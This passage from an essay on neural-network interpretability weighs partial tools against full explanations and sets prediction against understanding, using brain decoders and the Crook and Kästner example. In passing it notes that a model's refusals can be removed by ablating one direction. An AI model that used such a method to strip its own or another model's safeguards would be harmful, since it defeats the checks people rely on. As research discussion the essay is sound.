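Training can produce solutions with short descriptions. Waves explain most of what a network trained on modular addition does, and a line of fixed points explains how a sentiment classifier keeps a running score as it reads. These cases don't show how common such solutions are, because researchers tend to choose tasks they expect to be able to explain.

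The other reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. In 2025 and 2026 this became a dispute about what the field should aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now preferred to work on problems that matter for AI safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on practical tasks. In the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work.

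One argument for partial tools is that some already work. Researchers can stop a language model from refusing requests by removing a single direction, without knowing how the model decides what to refuse. By contrast, as Buck Shlegeris has complained, nobody has a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models. Testing a method on a practical task also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because they can see whether it helps.

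The argument for full explanation is that partial tools can miss faults. A direction that controls refusals on 98% of prompts doesn't explain the other 2%, and a hidden fault could be in the part that nobody has explained. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system will never do a certain thing therefore needs to explain the whole system, or at least prove limits on what the unexplained part can do. The Alignment Research Center has the same aim but doesn't require the explanation to be readable by people.

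Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point about precision applies to both sides. Monitoring or steering a model may need only a rough explanation, while a guarantee needs a very precise one. On the present evidence, partial tools are the only realistic option for large models already in use. That is a reason to use them now, but a partial explanation still does not provide a guarantee.

### Whether prediction is enough

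*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) argues that neuroscientists give up some understanding if they settle for accurate predictions when explanations are hard to find. One example is the decoder, a program that uses activity in the brain's motor cortex to predict which way a person or animal intends to move. Some patients use decoders to control a cursor or a robotic arm.

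A decoder from the 1980s assumes that each neuron fires most when the intended movement is in that neuron's preferred direction. It adds up the preferred directions, weighted by how much each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires ten times and one that prefers "left" fires three times, the decoder predicts movement mostly down and slightly to the left. Anyone can see how a change in firing would change the prediction. But the decoder also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, which is false. Recurrent networks make faster and more accurate decoders, but their builders can't say how a neuron's firing relates to the predicted movement without running the network.

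Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision and concludes that there is a trade-off between clarity and accuracy. Simple models are easy to understand because they are linear, make their assumptions explicit, suggest a wiring diagram and have a readable formula. Those features also prevent them from matching the complicated computation in the brain. Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to last because, even if researchers could write out the function that a trained network computes, it would have too many terms for anyone to grasp.

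Some neuroscientists have suggested defining understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta rejects this because a network can predict a neuron's responses perfectly without explaining why the neuron responds as it does. Chirimuuta also accepts that a false model can give us more understanding than an accurate one, since simplifying always involves some distortion.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the thing it models. They imagine a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model uses all five with different weights, but when she calculates the quantity in her head, she leaves out one factor and sometimes mixes up the weights.

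Suppose the true formula is 0.8*f*₁ + 0.9*f*₂ + 0.7*f*₃ + 0.2*f*₄ + 0.1*f*₅, and every factor is 10. The true value is 27. Bob predicts 20, while Alice, who leaves out the last factor, predicts 26. If *f*₃ doubles, the true value rises to 34 and Alice's prediction to 33, but Bob's stays at 20. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she knows more about how the quantity behaves.

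The example shows that a complicated model can lead to more understanding, but it assumes that Alice can interpret the weights in her model, which the builders of a recurrent decoder usually can't do. Crook and Kästner accept that researchers first have to interpret such a network, and that it is an empirical question whether they will succeed. They also think understanding normally comes from combining many models with other evidence, so no single model has to be both simple and accurate.

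Chirimuuta's examples of accurate but opaque models include a convolutional network that predicts the responses of retinal cells. Tanaka and colleagues reduced a network of this kind to three pathways. Their result supports Crook and Kästner's side of the disagreement, because the reduction gave neuroscientists a new hypothesis to test, which the network's accurate predictions alone had not done. However, the mouse experiments described earlier suggest that the hypothesis may be wrong about the retina.

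When the network itself is what we want to explain, the explanation takes the place of Alice's or Bob's model. A simple account that we understand completely may be worth less than a detailed one that we only partly follow. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, gives a related reason not to insist on simplicity. How easy people find a theory to use depends on their training and tools and can change with time, but whether the theory is true does not. Feeling that we understand something is also weak evidence that we do.

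Prediction without understanding may be enough when conditions stay the same and mistakes are easy to correct. A decoder that moves a cursor accurately is useful to a patient even if nobody can explain it. But when conditions change, a model that predicted well can fail. Between −5 and 5, Hasson and colleagues' network predicted the sine wave as well as the formula did, so no test in that range could have shown that the network would fail outside it.
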